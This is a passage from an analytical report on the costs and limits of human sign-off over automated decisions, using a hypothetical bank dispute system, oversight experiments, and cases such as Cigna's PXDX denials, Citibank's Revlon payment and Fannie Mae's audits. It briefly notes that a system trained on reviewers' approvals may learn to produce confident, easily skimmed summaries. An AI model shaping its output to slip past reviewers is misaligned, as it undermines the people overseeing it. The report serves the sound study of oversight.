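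Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the cost of evaluating projects. If each decision the system proposes is treated as a "project", their formula for a single reviewer gives the rule above, apart from the cost of delay. They also found that when nearly all projects are good, any scrutiny does more harm than good, because reviewers have many more chances to reject a good project than a bad one. A system that is right 98% of the time comes close to this case unless its errors cost far more than false overrides.

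A second layer of sign-off is harder to justify than the first. After the first reviewer has caught half of the 400 errors, the second receives 19,800 disputes containing 200 errors. Reviewing them costs $118,800 a month. If the second reviewer catches half of those errors, she saves $15,000, or about 76 cents per $6 review. Each error would have to cost the firm nearly $1,200 for her work to break even, twice the figure for the first reviewer. A third layer would roughly double it again. These estimates favor layered sign-off because they assume that the second reviewer is as likely to notice an error the first one missed as any other, when both may overlook the same things.

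Layers of review make more sense for a rare, very large payment. If 2% of such payments are wrong and an error costs $1 million, even a third reviewer who catches only one in twenty of the remaining errors saves far more than she costs.

### When the approver has no time to read

The catch rate depends heavily on how much time reviewers have, although the rule treats it as fixed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who can overrule her staff has formal authority over every proposal they bring her, but real authority only over those she understands well enough to judge.

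In their model, the manager chooses how much effort to put into learning about a proposal. If she learns enough, she picks the option she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves what her subordinate suggests, because an uninformed choice would probably be worse. Rubber-stamping is therefore a sensible response to ignorance, not necessarily a sign of laziness. A reviewer at the dispute desk who hasn't read a file is in the same position. The system is right 98% of the time, so reversing a refusal at random would almost certainly make things worse.

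A manager with too many subordinates learns less about each proposal and approves more that she would have rejected if she had examined them properly. She also investigates less when there is little time before a decision loses its value, and if she trusts the proposal enough, she approves it without checking at all. A reviewer who has ten seconds to release a card payment is in much the same position.

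Suppose the bank's reviewers have time to read only one file in ten, and catch every error in the files they read. Their overall catch rate is then 10%. They have formal authority over all 20,000 disputes but real authority over only 2,000, and the system decides the rest. If the bank still pays $6 for each approval, the break-even loss rises from $600 to $3,000.

A bank may try to make sign-off worth its cost by making reviews quicker and cheaper. If a $1 review catches 5% of errors, it saves 15 cents on average, and sign-off doesn't pay for itself until an error costs $1,000. The $1 review is worse value than the $6 one, although it looks better in the budget.

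Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, which is very close to delegation with audit. The subordinate can act without prior approval, but the manager may evaluate the result later and stop the activity. Reversing a decision at that point is expensive, so she does it only when the loss is serious. They find delegation more likely where a decision matters little to the manager or where she can trust her subordinate. These conditions correspond to a small loss per error and a low error rate in the rule.

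One of their main arguments for delegation does not apply to software. People put more effort into finding good projects when they know the boss won't overrule them. In the model, this effect is strong enough that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, so that they can't interfere too often. Trusting a dispute system doesn't make it perform better, so a bank that overloads its reviewers gains no extra initiative and catches fewer errors.

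### Random checks and penalties

When people know that someone may check their work, a few random checks can improve all of it. Becker (1968) gave the standard economic explanation in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from other uses of her time. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment makes the offence less attractive. If she is indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters her as much as a certain fine of $100.

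Checks cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another, so the cheapest policy in this simple case is to check very rarely and punish very heavily. Becker did not think this case described real offenders. He cited estimates from American crime data in which the likelihood of conviction usually deterred people more than the severity of the punishment. If so, halving the checks and doubling the fines would increase offences.

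Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a related problem in which one party knows the facts and the other must pay to verify them, as when an insurer checks whether a customer suffered a loss. In his main model, the insurer verifies every claim. He then showed that random checks can do better, because the threat of a check can be enough to keep customers honest.

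Suppose a customer gains $100 if a false claim succeeds and loses $900 if the insurer discovers it. If the insurer checks one claim in ten, her expected gain from lying is zero, and if it checks slightly more, she loses money on average. At $20 a check, this costs the insurer a little over $2,000 for 1,000 claims, compared with $20,000 for checking every claim. Townsend gave bank examinations and tax audits as examples of partly random checks.

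Both theories apply only to someone who knows about the checks, cares about the penalty and can change her behaviour. An employee who settles claims fits that description, but a dispute system has no money or career to lose, and it will misread the next courier record in the same way whether the bank audits 3% of its files or 30%. Its error rate changes only when someone changes the system, its instructions or its data. An audit of software therefore has to work mainly by detecting and correcting errors, though this is an inference from the two models, since neither economist wrote about software.

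A bank may expect too much from a small audit of an automated dispute system if it assumes the audit will work as it does with staff. Random checks on 3% of claims handlers' files might make the handlers more careful with the other 97%. The same audit of the dispute system protects the unchecked disputes only if it reveals a fault and the bank fixes it.

Penalties can still influence the people responsible for the system. Suppose the bank's contract makes the supplier pay for each error found in the audit. An audit of 600 disputes in 20,000 finds about 3% of errors, so the penalty would have to be $5,000 per error found for the supplier to face an expected cost of $150 per error made. With 12 errors in the sample, the supplier would pay $60,000 a month, the full cost of the system's mistakes. Few suppliers would sign such a contract, but a smaller penalty could still make them fix faults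 sooner. The executive who owns the mandate can also have a bonus or a career at stake. The supplier and the executive then have an incentive to dispute the audit's findings as well as to improve the system, so neither should choose the sample or mark the files.

A legal argument supports directing penalties this way. Aghion and Tirole describe the view among legal scholars that an employer with direct power to intervene should be liable for harm when the person who caused it can't pay for all of it. The same reasoning would apply to software, which can't pay for any of the harm it causes.

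Random checks with a real penalty can also deter fraud by the bank's customers and the shops they complain about, in the way Townsend described. Some customers will falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, and some shops will submit false delivery records. If they learn that software decides alone and which evidence it accepts, they may submit more of that evidence, and the error rate will rise. A bank should therefore estimate the error rate again after moving to delegation.

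### Rare disasters

An average loss of $150 can obscure a small chance of a much larger loss, such as from a fault that wrongly refuses every dispute for a week. A bank can include such an event in the rule if it can estimate its probability and cost. For example, a 1% chance each month of a fault that costs $2 million adds an expected loss of $20,000 a month, or $1 per dispute. If sign-off would prevent half of that loss, its benefit rises from $1.50 to $2 per dispute, still well below its $6 cost. The fault would have to cost $18 million for sign-off on every dispute to break even.

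The 1% monthly chance is close to a guess, because a bank with two years of records can't distinguish it from 0.1%. The cost comparison may depend on which figure is right. The catch rate is just as uncertain here, because reviewers who catch half of ordinary errors might miss every error from an unfamiliar fault, or might notice the fault within an hour.

The rule also fails for a loss that could ruin the bank. Averages are useful to a firm that makes the same kind of decision many times and survives its bad months, but a bank that could lose all its capital in one afternoon can't offset that loss against years of cheap processing. It needs a fixed limit on how much the system can lose before it stops, whatever the expected cost. Such a limit is often better protection than sign-off, since it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer noticing a pattern.

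### Harm without a price

The loss per error is also easy to measure too narrowly. Wrongful refusals often cost the bank very little, so if it counted only its own costs, it would conclude that it should do little about them. The loss has to include what customers lose, whether or not they complain.

Some of that harm has no market price. A customer may miss a rent payment, spend hours arguing or stop trusting banks. Becker (1974), in a reprint of *Crime and Punishment*, notes a similar gap in official figures on murder, which measured its cost by the victim's lost earnings and left out the value society places on life itself. The figures therefore understated the damage, even if each number was accurate.

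A bank can partly account for unpriced harm by working backwards from the break-even point. Sign-off breaks even at $600 per error, so the board can ask whether the average wrong decision is four times as harmful as the $150 estimate assumes. It probably isn't for most disputes over headphones, but it might be for a customer whose account is nearly empty. The bank could put such customers in a separate decision class with a higher loss per error. The board then has to state its judgment where others can challenge it, although the method doesn't produce a true price for distress.

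The rule does not account for who bears the errors. If people in large apartment buildings receive most of the wrongful refusals because couriers leave their parcels at the wrong door, the average loss is the same as if the refusals were spread evenly. The bank needs a separate limit on the error rate for such groups, even where the extra checks cost more than they save.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) shows how a firm might limit its overall error rate without estimating the cost of each error. Its method uses the system's confidence scores to choose which decisions to review, and is designed to review as few as possible while keeping the share of uncorrected errors below a target. This limit is guaranteed over a long run of decisions, with no assumption about how errors arise. The paper calls these reviews audits, but they correct errors before the result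 is final, so they are closer to selective sign-off.

The guarantee depends on reviewers correcting every error they see. Suppose the bank wants to reduce its error rate from 2% to 1% and chooses disputes for review at random. Reviewers who catch every error would need to read half of the disputes, while reviewers who catch half of the errors would need to read them all. Good confidence scores would reduce the number, but if reviewers miss most errors, the bank can't reach its target however it chooses the files. An overall target also doesn't protect any particular group, so the bank would have to set and check a separate target for each group it was worried about.

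### Rights that cost cannot override

The rule should not be applied where the law gives people a right to a human decision, such as a doctor's review of an insurer's denial. If an insurer counted the expected fine as a cost of delegation, it would break the law whenever the fine was small enough, like the offender in Becker's model. Legislators set penalties to enforce a duty, and paying the penalty does not give the insurer permission to ignore the duty.

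The rule can still help such an insurer decide how much to spend on the review it must provide. Suppose a $6 review catches half of wrongful denials and a $10 review catches 90%. With a 2% error rate and a loss of $5,000 per wrongful denial, the extra $4 prevents an average loss of $40 per decision, so the insurer should buy the better review even if the cheaper one would meet the legal standard. For card disputes with a loss of $150 per error, the extra $4 would prevent an average loss of only $1.20 at the same rates.

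Some customers also want a person to hear their case, even when the result will be the same. A bank can estimate what that is worth to them and count it as a benefit of sign-off, or offer an appeal to those who ask. But where the law gives customers the right to be heard by a person, the bank can't refuse them on the grounds that other customers prefer a faster answer.

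## Testing whether human sign-off catches errors

The cost comparison assumed that reviewers at the invented bank catch half of the system's wrong decisions. If they catch only a tenth, the bank pays the same $6 a file for a fifth of the benefit. Experiments give some idea of what to expect, but their results vary so much with the task and the screen reviewers use that a bank has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

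### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. At the dispute desk, a reviewer shows automation bias if the courier's record on her screen gives the wrong street and she still approves the automated refusal.

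One reason reviewers miss errors is that they see so many correct proposals. A reviewer who reads fifty files a day from a system that is right 98% of the time sees an average of one wrong proposal a day, and none on more than a third of days. After weeks of careful checks that mostly find nothing, she has good reason to check less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue" among people who oversee AI agents.

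Time pressure makes this worse. Comparing the courier's address with the customer's might take two minutes, while accepting the system's summary takes a few seconds, so a reviewer with a long queue will be tempted to accept it. People defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

The screen can also show the reviewer only one side of the case. Suppose it shows "Delivered and signed for" above a proposed refusal, and the address is in an attachment. She sees the evidence for refusing before any evidence against it, and she may never open the attachment. An explanation from the system won't necessarily help. If the system overlooked the address, its explanation won't mention it, and according to the same review, explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

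### The heart-sound trial

The most direct recent test of reviewers facing a failing system comes from medicine. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system.

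The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation. They then edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the final block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong, and each case had only two possible answers, so physicians were right whenever they rejected its advice. They therefore caught 58% of the AI's errors, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. After the experiment, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5%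 said they had noticed the decline.

The first block is just as relevant to a bank, because a bank's system is usually right. In that block, the physicians were 81% accurate, while the AI alone would have been 90% accurate. The physicians must therefore have reversed at least 9% of the AI's correct recommendations. At the dispute desk, reversing even 1% of correct decisions cancels almost all the benefit of catching errors.

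The researchers also tested a popular remedy, cognitive forcing, by having half of the physicians record their own classification before seeing the AI's. The researchers expected this to help people resist wrong advice, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the physicians who answered first were less accurate than the others, at 52% against 65%. Their initial answers had stayed about equally accurate throughout, so on balance they were giving up right answers they had already written down.

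Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. As the AI got worse, the physicians' confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the system, perhaps because they remembered the 96% accuracy figure. A physician who hears a murmur and then learns that a highly accurate machine detected nothing may doubt her own hearing. Bank reviewers who are told how accurate their system is may react the same way.

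The trial has limits. Eighteen of the 48 physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people for reasons unrelated to the AI, and few systems go from 90% to zero within forty cases. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the trial, Neely (2026) doubts that a credit officer or claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do any better. That is a guess, and the claims assessor might do better because deciding whether a faint sound is a murmur depends on perception, whereas a reviewer who compares two addresses can be certain that they don't match.

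### Experiments in which review helped

Wrong advice also made people less accurate in other medical studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

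Training in AI does not seem to prevent people from relying on flawed AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians with such training. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%.

The study closest to a bank's work gives a better result for human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether debt collectors' papers met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the person sued doesn't respond. They verified details such as the balance owed, the date of the last payment and the debtor's address. Across seven requirements, average accuracy was about 88% for reviewers working alone, about 93% for the AI alone, and about 94% for reviewers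 with the AI's help. The AI's help improved reviewers' accuracy most on the date of the last payment, from 78% to 88%.

The assisted reviewers did clearly better than unaided staff. Their gain over the AI alone was much smaller, and that is the comparison a bank needs if it is thinking of removing sign-off. The reviewers removed roughly one in seven of the AI's errors, after subtracting any new ones they introduced. They helped most with the debtor's address, where the AI alone was right 89% of the time and reviewers using it were right 92% of the time. They did slightly worse than the AI alone when checking whether the collector's request matched the original complaint. They also tended to rely too much on the AI's wrong recommendations, though the effect was small.

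These figures bear on a dispute in medicine over whether people should correct AI. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, argue in JAMA that when AI consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI together, so human correction is likely to make its results worse. The first block of the heart-sound trial fits that argument, but the default judgments mostly don't. In those, the AI alone beat the unaided reviewers on all seven requirements, and reviewers and AI together still beat the AI alone on six.

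Whether reviewers catch errors may depend on how the firm presents the AI's work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. A bank could similarly hide the AI's proposed refusal, ask a reviewer to type in the address on the courier's record, and have software compare it with the customer's.

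*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested another design, which adapted the analysis that a language model showed to people predicting incomes and repeat offending. Their decisions became more accurate, and they agreed with wrong recommendations less often than people who had never seen them. But Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people who checked a long list of an agent's steps and summaries missed small errors with large effects.

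None of these experiments shows what would happen at a particular bank. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. People in a study also know they are being watched, and they rarely have a backlog.

### Cigna's bulk denials

One account of sign-off under real working conditions concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each request would have taken 15,000 hours.

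The system, PXDX, compared the procedure on a doctor's bill with the diagnoses that Cigna accepted as reasons for it. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and one of Cigna's medical directors signed it. Former employees told the reporters that the directors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, about 3,000 every working day.

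One of the claims was a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so it could have learned very little about its error rate from a small number of successful appeals.

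Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said PXDX was simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm, and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the review took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of it, and that most people paid nothing extra if a claim was denied. It also said that it automatically paid the vast majority of claims in the process, and that the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. Cigna later asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over PXDX and described the article as "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. ProPublica replied that its story was about refusals to pay and had never described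 them as refusals of care.

Cigna's reply concerns how much harm the denials did, but it gives no alternative figure for the time per case and no evidence that the doctors ever caught a mistake. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies, but if the former employees are right, the doctors couldn't tell. A reviewer who can't see the patient's record can't catch an error that only the record would reveal, however careful she is.

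Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PXDX, told the reporters that reviewing a cheap claim properly could cost more than paying it. That is a reasonable argument for paying such claims automatically, but a poor one for putting a doctor's signature on automatic denials, particularly in a state where the law requires a doctor to review denials.

### Citibank's three approvers

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, according to Midpage's summary of the later appeal. Three people had approved the payment, and no AI was involved.

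Citibank was the agent for Revlon's $1.8 billion loan, so it received the company's payments and passed them on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one. Citibank's software, Flexcube, could handle the exchange only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it inside the bank.

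According to the trial court's 2021 opinion, staff had to enter the wash account in three separate fields, but the maker entered it in only one. A checker reviewed the entry, and a senior manager gave the final approval, noting that the principal was going to the wash account. All three wrongly believed that one field was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount.

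Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million. Lenders holding roughly $500 million more refused to return it because Revlon owed them the money, although most of the loan was not due for three years. The trial court ruled in their favour, which would have cost Citibank $500 million if the ruling had stood (Dickinson Law, *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022). An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020).

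The approvers appear to have looked at the payment before signing, but they missed the error because each of them checked it against the same false belief. A fourth colleague with the same training would probably have approved it too. A clerk who had never used Flexcube might have caught the error if she had seen only the interest Revlon owed and the amount about to leave the bank, which was more than a hundred times as large.

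### Why layers add less than expected

The cost comparison assumed that reviewers' mistakes are independent, so if two reviewers each catch half of the errors, only 25% get through. If the second reviewer instead catches only a tenth of what the first missed, 45% get through, and the bank is paying for a second review that catches few additional errors.

The second reviewer may catch few of the errors that the first one missed, even if she works carefully and independently. Suppose half of the system's errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and any reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer working alone would catch half of all errors. But the errors that reach the second reviewer are mostly hard ones, so she catches only 18% of them. The table applies these assumptions to the 400 wrong decisions that the invented bank's system makes each month.

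| Reviewers in sequence | Errors left if mistakes are independent | Errors left if half are easy and half hard | Errors left if each later reviewer catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 100 | 164 | 180 |
| Three | 50 | 146 | 162 |

A second reviewer may also be less careful because someone has already approved the file, and the first may be less careful because someone else will check it. A bank can reduce both effects by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second. Giving the second reviewer different evidence or a different question helps more, because two people who read the same summary tend to miss the same things. A test should measure how many of the errors missed by the first reviewer the second one catches, because her catch rate on files no one has reviewed will overstate the value of the second review.

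### How to run the test

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors for which it already knows the correct decision. The test needs five measurements or comparisons, most of which the bank can run within its ordinary queue.

1. **Plant known errors.** Auditors select old disputes in which they have established that the system was wrong, and return them to the queue as new proposals. The bank blocks these decisions from reaching customers or shops. Reviewers should know that the bank runs such tests but not which files are part of them.
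2. **Measure the catch rate and the time per case.** The bank records both for each type of error, and compares busy days with quiet ones. If a file takes two minutes to read and a reviewer approves it in fifteen seconds, she has not read it.
3. **Check the overrides.** An auditor decides each overridden dispute afresh, without knowing what the system proposed or what the reviewer did. Some approved disputes go into the same pile, so that the auditor can't guess.
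4. **Hide the AI's answer from some reviewers.** The bank splits its reviewers at random and gives both groups the same files, some with right proposals and some with wrong ones. One group sees the proposals and the other sees only the evidence.
5. **Compare both groups with the system alone.** If the reviewers who see the proposals make as many mistakes as the system would have made by itself, sign-off isn't improving the decisions.

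Suppose the reviewers who see only the evidence correctly decide 80 of 100 disputes that the system got wrong, while those who also see its proposals correctly decide 50. The proposals are then causing 30 mistakes, and the bank should change what the screen shows. If both groups get 50 right, hiding the proposals won't help, and the bank should look at the evidence, the training or the time allowed.

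The bank needs to plant enough errors to get a useful estimate of the share reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 50 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If they catch 10 out of 20, the range widens to about 30% to 70%. Planting 100 errors a month would raise the share of wrong proposals in the queue from 2% to about 2.5%, which is unlikely to change how reviewers behave.

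Planting many more errors would finish the test sooner, but reviewers who find a mistake in every third file will stay more alert than they would if only 2% of files had one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points to research in which people searching for something overlook it more often when it is rare. The paper also warns that tests with planted errors can overstate detection, probably because invented mistakes are often cruder than real ones. Using the system's own past errors reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because the bank can only plant errors of a kind that somebody has already found.

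Planted errors measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but not how often they overturn correct decisions. A reviewer who learns that the bank scores her on planted errors can improve her score by reversing anything slightly odd, which will harm customers. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for ultrasound scans, recommends recording a clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The record then shows when the AI led the clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one, as well as when it corrected a mistake. The dispute desk could do this for a sample of files. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers may later use to judge performance. A bank will get more honest results if it uses the test to judge the review process and not to set individual bonuses.

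The bank should decide before the test how it will act on the result. Neely suggests setting thresholds at which a decision must pass from the machine to a person. A bank might also set a minimum catch rate for its reviewers. If they fell below it, the bank would stop counting sign-off as a control in its risk assessment, then improve or replace the review. The bank should repeat the test when the system changes, because reviewers who learned to spot one version's mistakes may miss the next version's.

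### What an override rate leaves out

Many firms already track how often reviewers reverse the system's decisions, because this takes no extra work. A low rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, since even a perfect reviewer would rarely reverse the decisions of an accurate system.

Very different reviews can produce the same steady override rate. The next table compares three teams that each reverse 200 of the bank's 20,000 monthly dispute decisions, an override rate of 1%. Without review, 400 of the decisions would be wrong.

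| The team's 200 overrides | System errors left | New errors by reviewers | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Half correct | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Chosen at random (4 correct) | 396 | 196 | 592 |

A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell these teams apart, although one halves the number of wrong decisions and another raises it by almost half. A falling rate could mean that the system is improving or that the reviewers are giving up.

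Both overrides and approvals can be wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes studies in which judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations, but in one study only some of the judges did better than the algorithm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose model gives an uncertain prediction slightly in favour of granting a loan. If the loan officer tends to override such predictions and refuse applicants from a particular group, the overrides produce discrimination that the model alone would not have. A few decision-makers can spot applicants whom the model misjudges for lack of data, but the paper notes that nobody has worked out how to identify these decision-makers in advance. A bank could at least identify them afterwards by checking a year of overrides.

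### Whether oversight erodes the overseer's skill

A bank could run this test, get a good result and still see its reviewers' catch rate fall over the following years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its supervisors get less practice, so they are less prepared when it fails. At the dispute desk, someone who has investigated parcels for ten years knows which couriers' records are unreliable, but a recruit who has only ever approved proposals may never learn this.

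Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals, which can create a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may start producing confident summaries that are easy to skim, making careful review even less likely. A bank can break this loop by training its system on audited outcomes instead of approvals.

The evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI is suggestive but thin. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before and some after the doctors began using it for other patients. Their detection rate was about six percentage points lower in the later colonoscopies. Some experts thought fatigue had contributed, because the doctors were also doing more procedures. In the heart-sound trial, physicians' unaided accuracy held steady, but they used the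 AI for only one session, so the trial can't settle whether skill declines with longer use.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, so its overseer has to follow a plan while the agent is carrying it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their argument seems stronger for an agent that works for hours than for a system that proposes one refund at a time, because reviewing a single refund is much closer to judging a search result.

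Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, and their remedies include better screens, regular breaks, rotation between tasks, practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. The experiments on default judgments and adaptive analysis support the view that review design can help. But another of their remedies, having people record their own view first, failed in the heart-sound trial. A bank should therefore test each remedy before relying on it.

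Practice without AI is probably the easiest to justify. If each of the dispute desk's 19 or so reviewers handled about ten disputes a month with no proposal attached, at $20 per dispute, the work would cost around $4,000 a month. The reviewers would keep investigating parcels themselves, and the bank could track how well they decide unaided. It would also still have some people who could take over if it had to suspend the system.

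### What sign-off provides when it catches little

Even if the test shows that reviewers catch one error in twenty, sign-off still makes a person accountable for each decision. A customer who complains about a refusal can learn who approved it and ask that person to explain it, and an investigator knows whom to interview. This accountability is most useful when the reviewer had enough time and authority to decide otherwise. Without them, she can truthfully say only that she saw the proposal on her screen and clicked to approve it.

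Sign-off also guards against insider fraud, even if it misses many ordinary errors. Suppose an employee at the bank can edit customers' account details and wants to send refunds to a friend. If a second person with a separate login has to release each payment, the employee must recruit or deceive her. She may be poor at reading couriers' records and still notice that six customers share one account number. Even if she overlooks it, the employee can't be sure in advance that she will, which may be enough to deter him.

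This protection disappears if everyone in the office knows that she approves fifty files in ten seconds. Sign-off can also create a new opportunity for fraud, since a reviewer who can override the system can grant refunds to her friends. Someone else should therefore check a sample of overrides in favour of customers. A bank that wants sign-off mainly to prevent fraud could require two people to approve changes to account details and to the system's instructions, where a dishonest employee could do the most damage, and give them enough time to read what they approve. It doesn't need sign-off on all 20,000 disputes.

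## When delegation with later audit has worked and failed

A bank that finds its reviewers catch few errors still needs to know whether a later audit would do better. Few firms have audited AI decisions for long enough to tell, but three industries have for decades let outsiders make decisions under someone else's authority and checked the results afterwards. American mortgage lenders decide whether a loan meets the rules of the company that will buy it. Insurance agents around the world issue policies that bind insurers at Lloyd's of London. Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on behalf of the federal government.

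### Mortgage lenders and Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders and guarantees payment to the investors who fund them. It owns or guarantees about 24% of American home loans, according to its *Single-Family Credit Risk Management* (2026). Fannie Mae doesn't approve each loan before the lender makes it. The lender enters the application into Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated underwriting software, which gives a recommendation on whether the loan would be eligible for purchase. The lender then makes the loan and warrants (promises in its contract) that the loan meets Fannie Mae's requirements. The 2025 edition of *Single-Family Credit Risk Management* calls this a "delegated model".

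The lender has to check its own work first. Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires it to select loans for review at least monthly and finish the reviews within 90 days of the month in which it paid out the loans. The lender can choose a random 10% of its loans or a statistical sample designed for 95% confidence and 2% precision over six months, and reviewers must read the full file for each loan selected. It must also review loans that look risky, such as those whose borrowers stop paying almost immediately, but these can't replace the random sample because only a random sample gives an unbiased defect rate.

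The statistical option lets large lenders review far fewer files. A lender that makes 3,000 loans a month would review 1,800 files in six months under the 10% rule. If it expects defects in 1.5% of loans, the statistical option requires only about 140 files, which would contain two defects on average. A sample that small can reveal a very high defect rate, but it can't distinguish a 1.5% rate from a 3% one.

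Fannie Mae then draws its own random sample each month, plus a targeted sample of loans that its models flag. For some lenders, it also rereads files that the lender's reviewers have already checked, to test the reviewers as well as the loans. In Fannie Mae's *Understand Top Defects to Help Strengthen Loan Quality* (2026), the most common serious defect in the random sample is a borrower's false claim that the property would be their main home, while the targeted sample turns up more undisclosed debts.

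The false claims about main homes also show an advantage of checking later. Fannie Mae may discover one because the owner listed the property for rent after closing. An underwriter who signed off on the loan beforehand could have looked for warning signs but could not have seen that listing.

A minor defect leads only to feedback. If the lender paid too low a fee for the loan's risk, it pays the difference. If the loan was ineligible, or a defect has a larger effect on its price, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy it back or accept an alternative, such as a fee. Fannie Mae also reviews lenders' operations and can reduce or end its business with those that don't improve.

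Fannie Mae waives some of these claims when its own tools have checked the facts. If its validation service confirms a borrower's income from bank or tax data, the lender no longer has to buy back the loan over a mistake in that income. This seems fair to the lender, but Fannie Mae bears the cost if the service is wrong. Fannie Mae reports that loans with at least one digitally validated item are 33% less likely to have defects, though borrowers with simpler finances may account for some of that difference.

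### How often mortgage lenders get it wrong

The best-known public defect rate comes from ACES Quality Management, which sells quality-control software to lenders. Its *Q4 2025 ACES Mortgage QC Industry Trends* defines a critical defect as one that would make a loan uninsurable or ineligible for sale. Lenders found critical defects in an average of 1.50% of the loans they reviewed in 2025 and 1.52% in 2024, according to MBA NewsLink's *ACES*. These are the lenders' own findings, and ACES warns that its data doesn't precisely mirror the market.

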